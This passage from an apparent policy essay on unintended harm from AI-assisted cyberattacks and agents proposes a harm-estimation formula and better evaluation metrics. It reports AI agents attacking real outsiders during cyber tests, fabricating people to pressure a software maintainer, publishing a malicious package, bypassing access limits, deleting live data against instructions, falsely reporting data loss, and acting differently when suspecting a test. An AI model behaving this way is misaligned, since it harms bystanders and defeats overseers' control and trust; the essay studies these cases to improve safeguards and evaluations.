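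ARiES also covers only part of what can go wrong. It rates the model's contribution to the *requested* harm. The Sicarii affiliates, for example, wanted to lock files, but nobody is known to have asked for files that could never be unlocked. The permanent loss could raise only the impact part of the score, and only if Anthropic heard about it or foresaw it. The accidental exploit is also a hypothetical example. Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts for malicious activity, so they probably did not include a well-meaning beginner.

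Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse takes a related approach, describing uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. That definition would include unplanned harm. But the company assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, and a lost decryption key may not change any of them, because the attacker still reaches the same machines in the same time even though the victim can't recover the data.

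### Estimating the total

To estimate how much unplanned harm to expect, multiplication is the right method:

**Expected unplanned harm = operators × attempts by each × chance of reaching a real system × chance of an unplanned effect × average extra harm**

An attempt may be a ransomware attack or a beginner's new app. It reaches a real system when the ransomware runs on a victim's computer, or when the app goes live with other people's data in it. The extra harm is the actual harm minus the harm the operator's plan would have caused if it had worked.

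Multiplying is safe here because intent is not one of the factors, and if any factor is zero, there is no unplanned harm. The formula can handle the beginner with the accidental exploit because the result depends only on whether the exploit reaches a real system and what it does there.

The next figures are also invented. They describe a year when AI tools are new and unreliable, and a later year when they are better and more popular.

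| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Attempts by each | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of reaching a real system | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of an unplanned effect | 20% | 5% |
| Expected incidents | 20 | 250 |

The later year has more than twelve times as many incidents, even though its tools go wrong a quarter as often, because the number of attempts that reach a real system rose from 100 to 5,000. Keeping the total at 20 incidents would have required an error rate of 0.4%.

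Better models may lower the error rate without reducing the total number of incidents, if they also attract more operators and help more of them reach real systems. For example, if the number of attempts that reach real systems grows fiftyfold, the error rate has to fall to one-fiftieth of its current level just to keep the number of incidents the same.

Different precautions reduce different factors in the formula. When an AI model refuses to write ransomware, it reduces the number of attempts. Separating development and production databases, as Replit did, lowers the chance that an agent's mistake reaches live data. Backups reduce the extra harm from each accident. Halving any one factor halves the total, so a company that can cheaply halve another factor doesn't have to wait for more reliable models.

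### What counts as extra harm?

Suppose a ransomware attack would have cost a company $100,000 if it had gone as the criminals planned, but the decryptor fails and the company loses $250,000. The extra harm is $150,000. When the operator meant no harm, as with Lemkin's deleted database, the whole loss counts as extra harm.

Mistakes can also help victims. VolkLocker leaves a copy of its key behind, so a victim who finds it in time may lose less than the criminals intended. A complete estimate has to subtract such savings. If 200 accidents each added $150,000 to the damage and another 50 each saved a victim $100,000, the net extra harm would be $25 million, an average of $100,000 across all 250 accidents. An analyst who counted only cases that made headlines would probably miss the savings.

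### When averages mislead

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. In the later year of the example, the average operator makes 10 attempts, each with a 5% chance of an unplanned effect. Suppose half the operators make 2 attempts each with a 2% chance, and the other half make 18 attempts each with an 8% chance. The averages are the same, but the expected number of incidents rises from 250 to 370 because the operators who make the most attempts are also the most likely to cause an unplanned effect on each one. An analyst should therefore calculate the harm separately for groups that behave differently, such as ransomware affiliates and people building small apps.

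Shared tools also make the average number of accidents a poor guide to the worst case. If 5,000 attackers each used a different program, and each attack had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, there would almost always be between 200 and 300 accidents. If they all rented the same program, and it had a 5% chance of containing a fault that ruined every attack, there would probably be no accidents, but there would be a 5% chance of 5,000. The average is 250 in both cases. Ransomware sold as a service is closer to the second case, since VECT's affiliates all received the same fault.

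The last factor, the average extra harm, is least reliable when a few events cause most of the damage. If 249 accidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $4 million, though no accident cost close to that amount. Without the largest accident, the average would be $10,000. It would be better to publish an average for ordinary accidents and a separate estimate of the chance that any single accident causes more than a set amount of damage, such as the $1 billion in OpenAI's governance framework.

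### How much of this can anyone measure?

Nobody has good figures for any of the five factors. Anthropic's 832 accounts are only a selection from one company's bans, so they can't be used to estimate the number of operators. The chance of reaching a real system can't be estimated from Unit 42's malware samples, because many were research or test code that no criminal was trying to use. Nobody knows what share of ransomware is faulty, and few victims publish their losses.

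OpenAI says in its governance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offense. However, its published tiers describe abilities and do not include how often attacks go wrong. Such an estimate includes unplanned harm only if the analyst bases severity on what happens to victims, not on what attackers want.

The traditional risk formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact. The impact term could include accidental damage by criminals, but the formula would still leave out damage by innocent operators, because they intend no harm and their threat is therefore zero.

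### Is a separate count worth the trouble?

Counting unplanned harm separately can easily include the same loss twice. If an insurer estimates the cost of ransomware from victims' claims, the total already includes losses from broken decryptors, and adding them again would double-count them. An analyst who starts from criminals' aims leaves those losses out and needs to add them. The safest approach is to estimate the whole loss once and then split it into planned and unplanned parts. In the example above, the company's $250,000 loss becomes $100,000 of planned harm and $150,000 of unplanned harm.

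A single event may also involve both a misbehaving AI model and an operator's mistake. PocketOS lost its database because an agent ignored instructions and because the company didn't know what its access token allowed. An analyst can record both causes, as long as the loss appears only once in the total.

Past losses alone also aren't enough to predict future ones, because an insurer's records mostly reflect the attackers of earlier years. If novices make up a growing share of attackers and their tools fail in different ways, a total based on old claims will be wrong even if it included every loss at the time. Separating accidental losses from intended ones would let the insurer notice if one kind was growing.

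A more serious objection is that there is too little data to support any number. That is true, and an estimate to the nearest million dollars would be worthless. But a wide range would be more honest than leaving the harm out of the total, which has the same effect as assuming it is zero. That assumption is hard to justify after Sicarii, VECT and Moltbook.

AI companies already act on thin evidence when they think a danger is severe enough. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI accepts that safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized". It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. This approach is a good reason to consider a worm released by a novice, which could do great damage, though there is no public case of one yet. It is a weaker reason to spend much effort on the accidental loss of one small company's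 files.

Collecting better data might not take much extra work. People who record incidents could note what the operator was trying to do separately from what happened, and mark the aim as unknown when they have no evidence of it. Over a few years, this would give at least a rough estimate of the share of reported cases in which the harm was unintended, though not of how many accidents go unreported.

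### Do the same safeguards work whatever the intent?

The strongest argument against counting unintended harm separately is that when an AI model refuses to write ransomware, it prevents both the planned attack and any accident that would have come with it. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that detect and block requests for ransomware development or mass data theft as they come in. Requests can be blocked this way without determining whether the resulting tool would have worked.

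Some of the protections in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also work regardless of intent. One is to build the system so that the model lacks the access it would need to do harm, which stops mistakes as well as attacks. The industry still usually describes risk in terms of attackers. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) discusses which safeguards are enough for "mitigating offensive cyber risk".

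Other safeguards do depend on the user's aims. OpenAI's list includes giving access only to people who can be trusted not to use a model dangerously, and Anthropic has a verification program for people who do defensive security work. These checks can establish who somebody is and perhaps what they want, but an honest person may still not understand what an agent is about to do. Even among Yu and colleagues' experienced testers, most of those who used AI went outside the agreed limits.

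OpenAI also suggests that one protection against a misaligned model is that it will understand and follow instructions that rule out severe harm. But somebody has to give those instructions, and a novice who doesn't know that a test system is connected to a hospital's live system won't think to rule out harm to the live one.

The remedies differ most on whether to improve the tool. The best way to protect an innocent beginner's users is usually to help the beginner build a safer app. An AI company should not help a criminal make more dependable ransomware, even though some victims would then recover files they would otherwise lose. It can reduce the unplanned harm from criminal operators by preventing attacks or limiting what they reach, but it can't responsibly lower the error rate. For innocent operators, it can work on every part of the formula. This is a good reason to count the two groups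 separately, even if a model handles refusals the same way for both.

### What would companies and governments do differently?

Governments can try to deter destructive attacks by threatening heavier punishment for permanent damage. This might persuade a careful criminal to avoid causing it, but it can't influence an operator who doesn't know the damage could be permanent. A penalty for the attack itself might still deter that operator. If novices cause much of the permanent damage, governments should expect less from the heavier penalties and more from measures that stop attacks altogether.

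Accidents could also lead governments to respond wrongly. Anthropic observed in September that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because AI has given individuals tools that used to require a well-funded team. Investigators who find a ruined network may therefore be unsure both who attacked it and whether the attacker meant to destroy it. A state that mistakes a failed extortion for sabotage by a rival might retaliate for destruction that nobody intended. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake, as researchers did when they first took Azov, a deliberate wiper, for amateur work.

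A promise to restore files is worth less to a ransomware victim if the attack may have accidentally made them unrecoverable. Suppose a company would lose $1 million if it never got its files back, and paying is the only way it might recover them. If criminals can restore files in 90% of cases, paying up to $900,000 could make financial sense. At 40%, the limit falls to $400,000. These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out legal and moral reasons not to pay. A hospital that expects some attacks to be irreversible has a stronger reason to pay for offline backups than one that plans for ransomware as a temporary outage, which may spend its money on insurance and negotiators.

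AI companies face a harder decision about monitoring people who mean no harm. Guru and colleagues think beginners' accidental exploits deserve attention so that Anthropic can add safeguards. But very few users make something dangerous by mistake, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who haven't. Suppose 100 users in a million accidentally create something dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce about 1,090 flags, of which only 90, or about 8%, would be correct.

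An AI company would do better to watch for dangerous actions than to guess at intentions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that monitors OpenAI's own models during training and testing for data theft, destructive behavior and unauthorized access. OpenAI aims for the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes after something concerning comes to light. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched. That would probably be hard to justify for every customer's small project, but a company could reserve such checks for agents with access to live systems or for code that copies itself.

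How a company responds to a flag matters as much as the detector. If most flagged users have done nothing wrong, banning them would punish many innocent people. Pausing the agent to explain in plain language what it is about to do would take a minute or two and give beginners information they probably didn't have. A criminal could click past the explanation, so the company would still need to block clearly malicious requests.

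## What should evaluations of AI models measure?

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or what people can do with its help. Cyber evaluations mostly measure whether an attack reaches its goal. A test that records only this will miss any harm the operator did not plan.

### What counts as success

Many evaluations test a model on its own. In a capture-the-flag challenge, evaluators hide secret information (the flag) on another machine, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company prescribes no method for doing this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent might have to find protected data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to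 expert, and tracks how well successive models do at each.

Other evaluations test people. RAND's cyber trial compared how many people completed practice attacks with and without AI. Biology trials make similar comparisons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the rest with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* measured accuracy, which rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it.

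### A failed attack can still destroy data

Most of these scoring systems would not capture the damage from JADEPUFFER's attack in June 2026. If a test had set the agent the goal of a working extortion, the agent would have failed, because nobody kept the key needed to decrypt the data. Yet by Clark's account, the victim's data was gone. If the goal had been only to encrypt the data, the agent would have passed, but the score still wouldn't have shown that the loss was permanent.

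A low success rate may falsely reassure evaluators, because failed attacks can also do damage. For example, two models might each attempt 100 attacks on a test network. The first completes ten and does no damage when it fails. The second completes five but permanently destroys data in 40 of its 95 failures. The second model seems half as dangerous if evaluators count only completed attacks, but it would probably do far more damage if an unskilled operator used it against real companies.

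Evaluators understandably overlook accidental damage, because they can rebuild a test network after each run and lose almost nothing. Rebuilding the network also erases the evidence of damage, unless somebody has recorded it first.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent reads. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, may record "attack succeeded" both when the agent merely saves the attacker's note in a file that only the agent can read and when it does something much worse. A defence can also reduce the reported success rate to zero while the agent still acts outside its limits through a tool that the benchmark doesn't check. The paper proposes using a program to grade each action by severity, independently of the benchmark's verdict.

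### Benchmarks that record side effects

Some benchmarks already measure more than whether an agent completes its assigned task. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether agents given harmless goals achieve them by interfering with other useful work on the same machine. Something similar happened at PocketOS, where an agent fixing a credentials problem deleted the company's live data.

*SEAM* (2026) tests whether agents that operate a computer through its screen avoid everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions. An agent can spot these hazards only by combining two facts that are harmless separately. For example, an agent ordering lunch might have to connect a dish's ingredients with an allergy mentioned in an email. The benchmark has 150 rules for creating such hazards and compares what agents do when the danger is stated outright and when it isn't. The result, in the words of the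 paper's subtitle, is that agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway". The tasks use only two applications, both built for the benchmark, so behaviour in commercial software could differ.

Researchers have also begun to classify the damage. *ATBench* (2026) labels agents' runs by the type of harm, including financial loss, exposure of private information and damage to computer systems. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) adapts those labels for coding agents and lists destructive changes to a code repository as a source of harm.

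These benchmarks are still far from a common standard. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and found that only 16 evaluated failures at the level of individual actions. Few weighted harms by severity. The benchmarks also gave contradictory rankings of the same models, so a good score on one is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

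### Tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models on two ranges. In ten of those runs, agents acted on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

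In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the limits. The faulty description can't fully explain why agents went outside the limits, because they also did so in some runs with correct instructions.

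AISI found out because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The challenge measured success by whether the agent found the protected data, and that measure would not have revealed any of this.

Anthropic found a similar problem in July when it reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. In three incidents, involving six runs, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied the tests had left the connection open. In one incident, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

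The first review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. For instance, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

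These operators were all experts, so novices aren't the only people who lose control of agents. But their expertise helped them afterwards. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and Anthropic could search detailed records for damage that the victims had missed. A novice would probably have neither the alert nor the records, and might never learn that anything had happened.

AISI and Anthropic have since added controls that don't depend on the model's good behaviour. AISI (2026) wants test environments to prevent harm however the model behaves. It now expects its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

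### Models that recognise harm and cause it anyway

Evaluators probably can't save effort by asking a model whether an action would be harmful, because AISI's follow-up research suggests that the answer is a poor guide to what the model will do.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack on the software project in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, an agent works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

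After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They put that instruction in the summary, but a model might give it more weight if it were in the user's own request.

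A test has to record what the model does. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the most inconsistent. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about such harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges to measure whether a model will attack people unconnected with its task. They tested eight models and found that others behaved as Mythos 5 had. This is the closest published test to what would be needed to estimate unplanned harm, though it covers only one kind of attack.

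Newer models don't consistently do better. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, the most recent of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

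### What a closed test could record

The middle column of this table lists published work that already does some of this measurement. The suggestions in the right column are inferences from the accidents in earlier sections, not from that work.

| What to record | Published work | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Effects outside the assigned target | Järviniemi and colleagues; *ClashBench* | Record them even when the agent misses its goal |
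| Whether anyone can reverse the changes | Severity grades in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* | Try to restore the system with what the operator has left |
| Whether the person can say what the tool did | Confidence ratings in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Compare the person's account with the logs |
| Whether the person or model notices an error | Counts of models' reasoning about harm, by Järviniemi and colleagues | Plant a hazard and see who finds it, and when |
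| Whether the model warns or stops | Counts of attacks continued or abandoned, by the same researchers | Count clear warnings, and false alarms too |

Evaluators could test whether damage is reversible by copying the whole system before a run, comparing the copy with the result, and then asking the participant to undo the changes without using the copy. The copy matters because an agent's own account may be wrong. For example, JADEPUFFER's agent claimed that a backup existed, but Clark found no evidence of one.

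Evaluators would need only a few questions to measure a person's understanding: which files changed, which machines the tool reached, who can now read the data and whether anyone can undo the changes. Lemkin would have got the last question wrong, because he believed the Replit agent's false statement that his data was gone. Evaluators should ask these questions after the task, since asking earlier would prompt people to check things they would otherwise have ignored.

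Evaluators could plant a hazard copied from a known accident. In September, a coding agent deleted 48,000 files because a folder it was clearing out contained a link to files stored elsewhere. An evaluation might ask participants to clear out a similar folder. The evaluators would record whether the model or the participant noticed the link before the deletion, afterwards or never.

Warnings are harder to score because a model that warned about every action would never miss a danger, but people would soon click past its warnings. Evaluators should include safe tasks and count how often the model warns about them. They should also check whether participants understood the warnings, because a beginner may not understand even an accurate warning about access rules.

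### Volunteers are not offenders

People who volunteer for a study have agreed to follow rules and know that somebody is watching. Someone who rents ransomware on a criminal forum may be more persistent and probably cares less about strangers' data. The biology laboratory trial, held in mid-2025, gave every participant four hours of training in using AI and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get outside help. Someone who rents ransomware may have had no training but can ask other criminals for help.

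The share of volunteers who cause an accident therefore doesn't tell us the rate among criminals. Comparisons between models are more likely to hold outside the laboratory. If volunteers using one model destroy data three times as often as similar volunteers using another, criminals using the first model would probably also destroy data more often. The problem is much smaller for well-meaning beginners, because a volunteer building a booking app is very similar to a customer of Lovable.

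### Simulated bystanders

A closed network has no real bystanders to harm, so evaluators have to invent them. Capable models may notice that the setting is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They also suspect that the newer Opus 5.5 attacked less partly because it realised it might be being tested.

Models also make the opposite mistake. Mythos 5 took the real maintainer for an invented character, partly because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says nothing there is real. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret, because the model may behave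 differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

### Rare accidents need many runs

In Anthropic's July review, AI models broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If that were the true rate, evaluators would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event. The rate was probably higher among runs that had internet access, because the review also counted runs that only might have had it. In AISI's test, where access was always on, Mythos 5 strayed in about one run in five.

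Those calculations also assume that runs don't affect one another. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same challenge and victim. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Trials with people are far too small to measure rare events reliably. If 75 participants used AI and each had a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, there would be a 47% chance that none of them caused one.

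Planting hazards in tests partly solves this problem by making dangerous situations common. But the results then show only how people and models behave once a hazard is present. Suppose agents delete live data in 20% of tests where they can reach it, and one real project in 50 leaves its data within reach. Then about 0.4% of projects would lose data this way. Laboratory tests can't measure how many real projects leave their data within reach, so researchers would have to survey actual projects, as they have done for open databases.

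### What is safe to publish?

Detailed test results about a harmful tool could help somebody improve it, just as published flaws in ransomware help the criminals who wrote it. A company that trained its model to do better on a test of whether ransomware can restore files would also be training the model to write better ransomware.

Most of the measures in the table don't need harmful tasks. Evaluators can study lost keys by asking a model to encrypt a user's own archive and then restore it, and they can study straying agents with a routine database repair. *SEAM* uses fictitious people and contains no instructions for causing harm, so publishing it carries little risk of helping someone cause harm. However, a model that learns to look after keys in honest work may do the same for a criminal. That risk comes with making any AI model more competent, and keeping the test secret wouldn't remove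 it.

When evaluators test harmful tasks, they can publish how many runs they made, what share caused damage outside the target, how severe that damage was and whether it was reversible. They should withhold the tools, the full transcripts and the technical cause of any failure. Governments and potential victims would then learn how much accidental damage to expect, without criminals learning what to fix.

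Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluators' counts, which is uncomfortable when a company is testing its own product. AISI and Anthropic partly addressed this problem for their July incident by having a few researchers from each organisation study the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. AISI is also giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts for its own review.
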